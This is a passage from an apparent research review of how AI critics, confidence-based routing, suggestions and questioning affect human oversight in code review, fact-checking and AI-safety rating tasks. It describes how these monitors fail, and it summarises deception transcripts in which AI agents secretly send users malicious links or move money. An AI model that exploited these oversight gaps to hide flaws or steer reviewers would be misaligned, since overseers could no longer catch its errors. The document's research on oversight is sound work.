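Developers with GPT-4's review reported more problems in total but no more of the planted ones. The extra problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their average was 2.2 for the planted problems and 1.6 for GPT-4's additional findings. The reviews didn't save time, because developers had to read the comments and check them against the code. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

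Although the medians were equal, developers with GPT-4's reviews may have found fewer of the problems the reviews missed. The reviews named an average of 42% of the planted problems, and developers kept most of the comments. If developers found the same total with and without a review, any gain on the named problems must have been offset by an equal loss on the rest. The loss would be zero only if developers working alone found the named problems about as often as developers who had the review. That seems unlikely, since developers working alone found only half of the planted problems overall.

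The locations of the developers' comments support this reading. Those who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the places it had pointed to. They still added nearly five problems of their own per review, but these rarely included planted problems that GPT-4 had missed. Together, the aided developers covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those working alone. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both groups, so the aided group's total was lower because its reviews overlapped more. A team that uses two reviewers to cover each other's gaps would lose some of that protection if both started from the same AI review.

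This is still indirect evidence of harm. The argument compares a median with an average, and Tufano and colleagues don't report how often each group found the problems that GPT-4 had missed. Their sample is also small, and by their regression, the odds of finding a planted problem with GPT-4's review could be anywhere from half to twice the odds without it.

Developers may nevertheless prefer to see the AI's review first. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten developers at a Swedish company try an assistant that reviewed the code before they did and one that only answered questions. Most preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where there is probably the most for a reviewer to miss. The study did not measure how many bugs the developers found.

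### Bugs that newer models miss

GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted problems, and newer models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The agents could search the whole codebase and run programs. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, did so in 47.7%.

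Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was accepted, and the other half were found only later. The best agent caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The bugs that people missed were therefore harder for the AI too, but it still caught most of them. This is strong evidence that a good critic can help on hard cases.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure combines separate reviews, so it assumes that people working with the agent would still catch everything they caught alone. The total includes the 10.2% of bugs that people caught and the agent missed. If people accepted all the agent's correct comments but looked at nothing else, they would miss those bugs, and the total would fall to 71.9%.

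Agents were best at catching bugs that were visible in the changed lines. They did worse when spotting the bug required reading other files, knowing the project or running the program, and when the change was large. They were also better at catching severe bugs than minor ones, so the 2024 finding that AI reviews mostly add reports of minor problems may no longer hold. On two large private codebases at one company, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, detection fell by up to 25.5 points.

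Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, then, an overseer would have seen a comment on the right file about something else. Such a comment might lead the overseer to the bug, or it might make them think the file had already been checked carefully. The study did not test people using the reviews, so nobody knows which happens more often.

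Some of the missed bugs would probably mislead a person too. In one change, a code comment and the author's description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model accepted it.

### Objections to sound code

The open-source benchmark contains no correct changes, so it cannot measure how often an agent objects to correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with five older models on short programs, each in a correct and a buggy version. The models judged whether each program met its written description. In one condition they gave only a verdict, in another they also explained it, and in the third they explained any rejection and proposed a fix.

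On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct programs and accepted 4 buggy ones when asked only for a verdict. When it also had to explain its verdict and fix the code, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones, 77 more than before. With the same change in instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught three more bugs and raised 16 more false alarms. Asking for an explanation without a fix had a less consistent effect, and two of the five models wrongly rejected slightly fewer programs on these tasks when they had to give one.

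Asking a model for a critique can change its verdict, often by making it more likely to reject the program. The critiques were also often hard to check. In nearly half of the wrong rejections across all the tasks, the model claimed broadly that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that a reader could test. A claim like "the algorithm is incorrect" gives an overseer little more to go on than a bare verdict. In another 14% of the wrong rejections, the model cited a requirement that was not in the description.

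Newer models can still miss most bugs in code that has passed basic tests. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had one AI model write short functions and kept those that passed a visible set of tests. A hidden set then separated the correct functions from the defective ones. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defects in a single reading. When it read each function eight times, at least one reading caught the defect in 30.0% of the defective functions, but at least one also raised a blocking objection to 16.0% of the correct ones.

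These figures are far below the 72% for open-source bugs, partly because many of the defects were not clear mistakes. Three families of auditor models all missed 57 of the 110 defective functions. In 44 of those 57, according to two AI raters, the written description did not specify what the function should do in the case the hidden test examined, so a careful human overseer could not have been sure of the right answer either.

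A critic's instructions can also substantially shift its threshold for objecting. In a test on scientific code, Dong first presented a whole research problem as the task, although each program was meant to carry out only one step. The auditor objected to 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. When the instructions named the single step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. By the signal detection formulas, the threshold c rose from −0.82 to −0.12, while discrimination d′ rose only from 0.67 to 0.97. An overseer who doesn't know the critic's instructions can't easily tell how much weight to give an objection or the lack of one.

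### Why an overseer can check a critique but not its silence

An overseer who receives only a verdict has to trust it or repeat the whole review. A specific critique lets them check one claim instead. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, one of the planted bugs that GPT-4 missed made a function convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. If GPT-4 had named the line, the developers could have confirmed the bug almost at once. Because it didn't, they could find the bug only by reading the code as they would have without an assistant.

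Being able to check a critique reduces the loss from false objections in the break-even formula, because people follow fewer of them. It doesn't reduce the loss from missed flaws. If overseers are reassured when a critic raises no objection, as readers of mammograms were when a prompt was missing, they have no claim to check that might correct them. Questioning the critic, or having two models debate the answer, might produce more claims, but some flaws could still go unmentioned.

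How much reassurance silence should provide depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose 20% of programs are defective, and the critic performs as Dong found over eight readings, objecting to 30% of defective programs and 16% of correct ones. If it raises no objection, the chance that a program is defective is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.70}{0.20 \times 0.70 + 0.80 \times 0.84} \approx 0.17$$

Eight readings without an objection lower the risk of a defect only from 20% to 17%. A critic that caught 72% of defects, with the same false-alarm rate, would lower it to about 8%. An overseer who learned from ordinary bugs to trust a critic when it raises no objection would therefore underestimate the risk by about half on code whose bugs had already passed the obvious tests.

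A check that never raises a false alarm can still miss faults. Dong tested a program that checks whether the numbers in a scientific report match their sources. It flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. An overseer who had only the program would have seen no difference between the 25 false reports and sound ones.

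## Human raters with AI help where the AI is unsure

The experiments with summaries and code seldom compared aided and unaided people on the flaws that the critic had missed. Two research groups have since come closer to that comparison. Both had people judge items on which an AI had low confidence, with and without its help, and then separated the items the AI got right from those it got wrong. Harm on low-confidence items would matter a great deal, because an organisation that lets AI do most of its checking would naturally pass those items to a person. One group found clear harm from some kinds of help. The other found that help did little for people on the items the AI got wrong, but did not make their judgments measurably worse.

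### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI checker judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the researchers had trained to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 50%, when the runs were evenly split, to 100%.

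The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences overall. Crowd workers, who could search the web themselves, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But the checker's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence fell, and the workers' fell less. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on 60.5% and the workers' majority vote on 71.3%.

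Routing by confidence uses this difference by accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the remaining cases to people. With a threshold of 62%, people's votes corrected a net total of about 30 of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy over the full set from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012). This gain is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

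With routing, even perfect raters can correct only the errors that are sent to them. The checker misjudged about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. For the other 125, its confidence was high enough that the system accepted its verdict without human review.

### Nine ways to show the checker's work

Jain and colleagues tested whether people would do better on the 280 sentences if they could see the checker's work. The checker was less accurate than people on these sentences, so its help could easily have made people less accurate too. The experiment compared nine kinds of help with an unaided condition, using ten separate groups averaging 72 people. One group saw only the checker's search queries and results. Another also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence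 score. The last saw a "debate" made of two full outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The researchers warned all the aided groups that the information could be misleading.

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. (The unaided 71.3% in the third column happens to equal the majority vote's score on all 280, but it is a different measurement.)

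| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. Verdicts with reasoning raised accuracy by 14.7 points on sentences the checker judged correctly, one of the largest gains, and lowered it by about 16.5 points on those it misjudged, the largest loss. That loss is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the verdicts made raters less accurate on those sentences, not just dependent on the checker.

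The checker misjudged 39.5% of these sentences. By the break-even formula, the loss that would exactly cancel the gain is

$$\frac{(1 - 0.395) \times 14.7}{0.395} \approx 22.5 \text{ points}$$

The actual loss was smaller, so average accuracy rose by about 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. If the gain and loss stayed the same, the display would lower average accuracy once the checker's error rate reached 47%.

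The sentences where the harm occurred were also harder for people, since unaided raters did about ten points worse on them. This is close to the harm on hard cases defined at the start, but Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the checker was wrong, not by how many people failed on them. Some of the sentences the checker misjudged will have been easy for most raters, and the published figures don't show whether its verdicts did more harm on those or on the hard ones.

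Telling raters that the checker was unsure did not stop it from lowering their accuracy when it was wrong. Some groups saw its confidence as a percentage with a label such as "low", and the true figure was 62% or less on all of these sentences. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning, verdicts and this score did significantly worse than unaided raters where the checker was wrong (p < 0.001). A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy significantly (p = 0.042). A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, lowered accuracy by amounts that could be due to chance.

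Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Raters in another test earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Unaided raters with the bonus scored 67.1% where the checker was wrong, up from 61.4% without it (p = 0.049), so people could do better on the hard sentences if they tried harder. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus (p < 0.001), so laziness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The aided raters worked a week after the unaided ones, which weakens the comparison slightly, but the gap is large.

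### Evidence without a conclusion

Search results with quoted evidence were the only kind of help that significantly raised average accuracy on the 280 sentences. They added 8 points where the checker was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher than without help, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures imply that this kind of help would do no harm however often the checker was wrong, but judging by the standard errors for the other displays, the experiment could have missed a true loss of about four points.

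Evidence from a mistaken checker can still be useful, because a checker can find the right source and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotation may draw the right one. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified the checker as right or wrong by its final verdict alone, so some of the evidence behind its wrong verdicts was probably sound. We can learn less from the experiment about cases where the checker never found the decisive source, or where someone chose the quotations to mislead.

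The selection of quotations seems to have mattered more than the extra reading. Raters took longer with every kind of help than without it. They took longest with search results alone, which didn't improve their accuracy. The debate was twice as long as the next longest display. It didn't help raters when the checker was right or harm them when it was wrong, perhaps because they ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the checker to argue for a given side, so this was a weak test of debate.

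The groups that saw reasoning and verdicts had the same kind of evidence on screen, so having evidence available isn't enough. A fact-checking experiment by Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, suggests one reason. For each of eight claims, 208 crowd workers saw an AI's verdict, its certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Two groups also received a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's certainty, while a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and score. In the third group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given explanations. Some participants apparently relied on the explanation instead of reading all the evidence.

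Even so, the explanations did not make participants significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Across all groups, participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Instead of accepting a verdict, they could ask for more research, which let them turn it down without committing to the opposite one. Warren and colleagues also had no unaided group and no group without access to evidence. Their results show that people will read evidence when it is one click away, but do not show that reading it protects them from accepting wrong verdicts.

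### What happened as raters gained practice

The ten groups were too small for a useful majority vote on each sentence, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 raters. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The combined system, in which the AI decided the rest, reached 91.3%, significantly higher than the 89.3% it reached when the AI routed sentences to unaided people (p = 0.001).

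However, the researchers did not run a new unaided group alongside these raters. The 89.3% came from the first wave of the study, and earlier participants could join the later one. Some of the two-point difference could therefore come from practice rather than the evidence.

The missing comparison comes from a third wave, in which raters from the same pool judged all 1,918 sentences, either unaided or with one of three kinds of help. Many had done this task or similar ones by then, and unaided raters were more accurate than in earlier waves. Their individual accuracy was 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second. Because the study compared waves and did not follow individuals, weaker raters dropping out could explain part of the improvement.

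| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| The AI itself | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, repeat of the second wave | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Practised raters with all of these and confidence scores | 88.9% |

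Practised raters achieved half of the two-point gain without help, and evidence added only 0.2 points. They also had fewer votes per sentence than the raters behind the 91.3%, which would have lowered their score. The combined system did reach 91.3%, but it is doubtful how much of that result is due to the evidence.

Verdicts with confidence scores now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% unaided to 70.0% (p = 0.004). In the second wave, the harm from verdicts had showed up only on the sentences the checker misjudged, and the benefit of its correct verdicts had offset it. For practised raters, that benefit was no longer large enough to offset the harm. An organisation that had tested this display on beginners would have seen no average harm, and could have kept using it after its raters had improved to the point where it lowered their accuracy.

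The break-even formula predicts roughly this result. Suppose raters respond to verdicts and reasoning as they did in the second wave, correcting the same share of their errors and changing the same share of their right answers to wrong ones. As their unaided error rate on these sentences falls from 32.7% to 25.9%, the gain shrinks from 14.7 points to about 11.6 and the loss grows from 16.5 to about 18.2. The break-even error rate then falls from 47% to 39%, almost exactly the checker's own error rate. Practice alone could therefore have removed the benefit of the verdicts, even if raters trusted the checker no more than before. This is consistent with the finding that practised raters who saw verdicts without confidence scores did not differ significantly in accuracy from unaided raters. It does not explain why adding the scores made the results worse.

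Jain and colleagues also found that the most useful display depends on which sentences people judge. On sentences where the checker was more confident, some displays that included its verdicts did better than evidence alone, as one would expect when the verdicts are nearly always right. A trial on a representative sample could therefore favour a display that makes people's judgments worse on the uncertain cases, which are the only ones they would see once routing was in place.

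### When low confidence marks items that are hard for everyone

Xu and colleagues tested routing and assistance on a much wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 items came from nine datasets and included expert exam questions, factual searches, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving a user or sabotaging its task. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and rated its own confidence. About 420 crowd workers answered without AI help. The researchers dropped one dataset that the model had almost completely solved, used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing thresholds, and tested the system on the other 952.

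Routing improved accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% of test items for the AI alone to 69.3% for the best routing method, a difference of about four items. A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer when either the people or the AI had one, would have reached 77.8%. People got 85 items right that the AI got wrong, but the system sent only 9 of them to people.

Across the whole benchmark, a randomly chosen right answer from the AI had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. But routing requires finding the items on which people would do better than the AI, which is different from finding the AI's errors. The AI's average confidence was 0.81 where it and people were both right, 0.77 where only the AI was right, 0.65 where only people were right and 0.52 where both were wrong. A low threshold therefore mostly selects items that people also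 get wrong.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, people beat the checker by almost 11 points on the sentences it was unsure about. In the study by Xu and colleagues, individual unaided raters scored 28.4% on the items where the AI was least confident, and the AI scored 37.7%. The difference is probably due partly to the tasks. People can look up a factual claim they are unsure about, and a claim that the AI is unsure about is not necessarily harder to look up. Searching is much less likely to help a lay rater answer a graduate-level chemistry question.

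On the deception transcripts, a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to have the higher confidence score, and rescaling the scores cannot fix that. The worst case was SHADE-Arena, a dataset of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The model was highly confident but wrong on about 40% of these transcripts. A perfect router would have gained 22 points on SHADE-Arena, more than on any other dataset, but the actual router gained nothing. This failure is the more worrying one for oversight because human review could add most in deception cases, and a system that routes by confidence would seldom send those cases to a person.

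### Two suggestions instead of one verdict

The assistance experiments used the items on which the AI was least confident, usually the bottom tenth of each dataset, which left 122 items for testing. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Showing two answers might keep raters thinking, because they can't simply accept a single suggestion. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%.

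With AI help, raters' accuracy clearly improved only on items the AI got right, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and note that raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong. But aided raters did no worse than unaided ones on these items, so by this report's definition the study shows no over-reliance on average.

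The 61% is also less alarming than it sounds. Xu and colleagues counted the AI as wrong when its most common answer over 20 attempts was wrong, so one of the two suggestions on screen could still be correct. Raters who adopted a suggestion on these items were right 22% of the time, below the 28.9% for aided raters who rejected both suggestions but slightly above the 19.3% for people who saw no suggestions.

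AI help also had much less room to do harm here than in the fact-checking study, because unaided raters were right on only 19.3% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% in that study. The absence of measurable harm is therefore weak evidence that showing two suggestions is safe. Showing them might harm raters who could answer more of the items alone.

On some items, the AI's suggestions may have made raters less accurate. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, both suggestions were wrong and the majority of aided raters got the item wrong, though the unaided majority had got it right. Eight of these were factual searches. Others asked raters to judge which joke was funnier or which films were similar, and people may have overruled good instincts. Others involved long logical expressions, which raters could avoid working through by accepting a suggestion. But each majority came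 from about three people, so some of these reversals would have happened by chance. Raters also sometimes missed a correct answer because it was the second suggestion. They seem to have settled on the first and paid less attention to the other.

The two suggestions improved majority votes less than individual answers. Without help, voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%, because people made different mistakes and the votes cancelled some of them out. With the suggestions, voting raised it only from 38.3% to 38.5%, probably because everyone had seen the same suggestions and so tended to make the same mistakes. An organisation that relies on several raters per item would therefore gain about three points from the suggestions, rather than the ten that individuals gained.

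The instructions allowed participants to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some of the "unaided" baseline answers may therefore have had AI help, which would make the measured effect of the suggestions too small.

### Splitting the question into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried asking people about only the parts of a problem where the AI was unsure. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average, and answered them all. Raters had to supply their own answer wherever the model's confidence was below 0.8, which was true of a fifth of the smaller questions. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

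This worked on some questions that consist of separate steps, such as who won the election in the year a certain politician was born, which takes two searches. On 20 factual search questions, the share with a correct final answer rose from 45% for the unaided majority to 55%. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, though there were only 12 of them.

The low-confidence test items included 17 transcripts about deception, each with a yes-or-no question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Unaided majorities were right on 9 of them, and the split-up procedure was right on none. Random guessing would almost certainly have got some right, so the procedure itself must have gone wrong.

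The model broke two transcripts into lists of smaller questions, none of which was about whether the assistant could be trusted. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model wrote ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In the other, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them with high confidence, and left nothing for the human to do.

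The harm came from letting the model decide what the person should look at. People were hardly ever asked to spot deception, so the result doesn't show that the procedure made them worse at it. When a critic fails to mention a flaw, the overseer can still read the code, but here overseers could influence the final answer only by answering the model's questions.

### A larger study with more to lose

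A follow-up study provides some evidence on whether suggestions do harm when people would get more answers right without them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as spotting lies by a model or unsafe plans by a robot. They used all the items, not only those where the AI was unsure. One kind of help showed up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with the model's confidence hidden to stop people from simply following its top answer. The other had Gemini split the task into parts, with instructions to explain how each part related to the overall question.

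| Majority vote of raters | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers, items the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Splitting into parts, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Splitting into parts, items the AI got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With both kinds of help, average accuracy changed by no more than two points, but accuracy was about 15 points lower where the AI was wrong. If the help caused this drop, it stopped people from making about 40% of the corrections they would otherwise have made. Hiding the model's preferences did not prevent this. On two of the datasets, raters who picked from the list chose the right candidate only 11% and 16% of the time when the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right.

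These figures are weaker evidence of harm than their size suggests. The researchers collected each condition as a separate study and cannot show that they assigned people to conditions at random. They also classified items by whether the model was wrong when tested alone, but on two datasets the tested model could search the web and the version helping people could not. The advice people saw was therefore sometimes wrong on items the tested model got right, and the reverse could also happen. Accuracy on the factual search questions fell by 26 points when people saw candidate answers, probably partly because those answers came from a model that could not search the web.

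Shi and colleagues also report catching two errors in their own data that would have distorted the comparison. The factual search data included older unaided ratings by mistake, so the unaided group had about seven votes per question and the aided groups about three. More votes make a majority more accurate, so the extra ones made AI help look worse than it was. On another dataset, the software that read the answers had discarded a quarter of the unaided ones without warning because of their formatting, which made AI help look better than it was. Small differences in how researchers collect and count answers can produce effects as large as those they are looking for.

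Routing did not make up for the losses. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI. Jain and colleagues had succeeded with routing by confidence on one fact-checking task with a well-calibrated checker. On the broader sets of tasks in the two later studies, nobody has yet found a reliable signal for when to believe the person.

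All three studies used crowd workers, and experts could have answered most of the items. Specialists would have more accuracy to lose from wrong advice, though they might also be better at recognising it. The closest available substitute for specialists is the group of practised raters in the fact-checking study, and the display with verdicts and confidence scores made them perform worse.

The follow-up's most direct example of an oversight failure involves detailed plans for household robots, some of them unsafe. Majority votes by unaided raters were correct on 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% when raters saw candidate answers and 84.9% when the task was split into parts. Accuracy on the safe plans rose, so people with help were evidently more willing to approve a plan, whether or not it was safe. Only 11 people supplied the unaided judgements, so a few unusually careful raters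 could account for part of the gap. If the gap is real, the candidate answers raised the share of unsafe plans that passed human review from about 10% to 19%.

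## Questioning a model that is usually right

Raters in the studies so far mostly read whatever help the researchers had prepared. An overseer can also question a model by asking for its reasons, rephrasing the question and checking whether the answers agree. A 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues gave encouraging early evidence that this can help, because people who chatted with the model did better than both the model alone and unaided people.

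| | Exam questions | Story questions, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants kept notes on what worked. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each option in a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake couldn't carry over. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and checked that it was in the text.

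These techniques might also work on stronger models, but the study gives reasons for caution. On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose by less. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which techniques worked. Nobody could reveal the right answers to an overseer whose model knows more than any available expert.

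### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). In a replication, the figures were 5.8 and 3.6. The story questions showed no such pattern. They suggest that, on the exams, people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

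The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about hard questions and would get more of those wrong anyway. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could explain the whole result. Each exam question had four options. People who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will score 57%, which is what participants scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer wherever they would have guessed, and it is right there as often as it is overall, they will score

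$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

Participants scored the same with the model. The model was probably less accurate on the questions whose answers people didn't know, so the questioning may still have helped. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score. Checking quotations against the text may account for the difference.

This strategy stops working as models improve. Let $q$ be the share of questions people answer themselves, $r$ their accuracy on those questions, and $m$ the model's accuracy on the same ones. Compared with accepting every answer from the model, people gain

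$$q\,(r - m)$$

If people answer 43% of the questions themselves, all correctly, and accept the model's answers to the rest, their gain over the model alone depends on how it would have done on the questions they answered. They gain 18 percentage points if it would have got 57% of those right, but only 2 if it would have got 95% right. Once the model knows everything they know, they gain nothing, and they lose accuracy if they overrule it by mistake. They also accept all of the model's errors on the questions they can't answer, which are the hard cases for them.

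### Three right answers and one wrong

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people could rarely rely on their own knowledge. They gave each of 192 crowd workers four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, an early OpenAI model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions explained the techniques Bowman's participants had recommended. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, questioned the model, and estimated again.

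Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored significantly higher, at 75%, if they had accepted every answer the model gave (p = 0.007).

On average, participants moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The average shift would take someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer to 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong, so participants could tell the two apart to some extent. But on the questions the model got wrong, they gave the right answer a lower probability after questioning the model than before, so relying on it made their judgments worse.

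Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong answer, and 72 rejected it. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model supported the right answer this time and did not overtly contradict itself. In another 12, participants already knew the answer, broke the rules, seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. So questioning exposed the error in about one in five of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not expose a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

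Before the conversation, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who did scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were significantly more accurate on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), with no clear loss on those it got right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, it shows that a useful aid can make little difference to the average score. Only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, so even a 16-point improvement on those questions adds just four points to the total.

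### Online research that supported the wrong answer

A chat with the model gives an overseer no independent source, so Recchia and colleagues next let people check its answers online. They hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching without AI tools. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

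Participants scored 74% without the list and 73% with it, so they again did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the many claims in a long answer can be true even when its conclusion is false, and someone who looks up a true one may take it as support for the conclusion.

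The questions themselves may also have misled people. GPT-4 may have gone wrong on questions where the easiest evidence to find points to the wrong answer. People researching those questions would then have become more confident in that answer even without seeing GPT-4's. Testing this requires a large group to research the same questions without the AI answer.

The researchers recruited ten such people separately from the main experiment. They averaged 73%, so GPT-4's answers seem to have added almost nothing to what people could find out for themselves. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, or about six questions, compared with two or three questions in the aided groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 aided participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have pulled aided participants' scores towards its own,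 which would help people who are weak at research and hold back those who are strong. The UK screening trial found a similar pattern among readers of mammograms, but ten unaided people are too few to provide more than a hint of this effect.

GPT-4's suggestions about what to look into did not help people catch its errors. Participants moved towards its wrong answers just as much with the suggestions as without them, and they moved towards its right answers less when they had the suggestions. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

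### Consultancy and debate

In research on scalable oversight, consultancy is a setup in which a judge questions a single expert and then decides. The expert, or consultant, is a person or a model that argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is usually in the judge's position.

Debate adds a second expert, who argues for the opposite answer. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If a single consultant leaves out the decisive fact, the judge may never think to ask about it, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring it up.

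Written arguments did not help judges in early tests. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Seeing an argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate, although short quotations from the story did. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals and gave selected judges five minutes. These judges were right 75% of the time with quotations alone, 73% with arguments as well, and 72% with rebuttals too. The differences were not significant. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a one-turn debate made no clear difference either.

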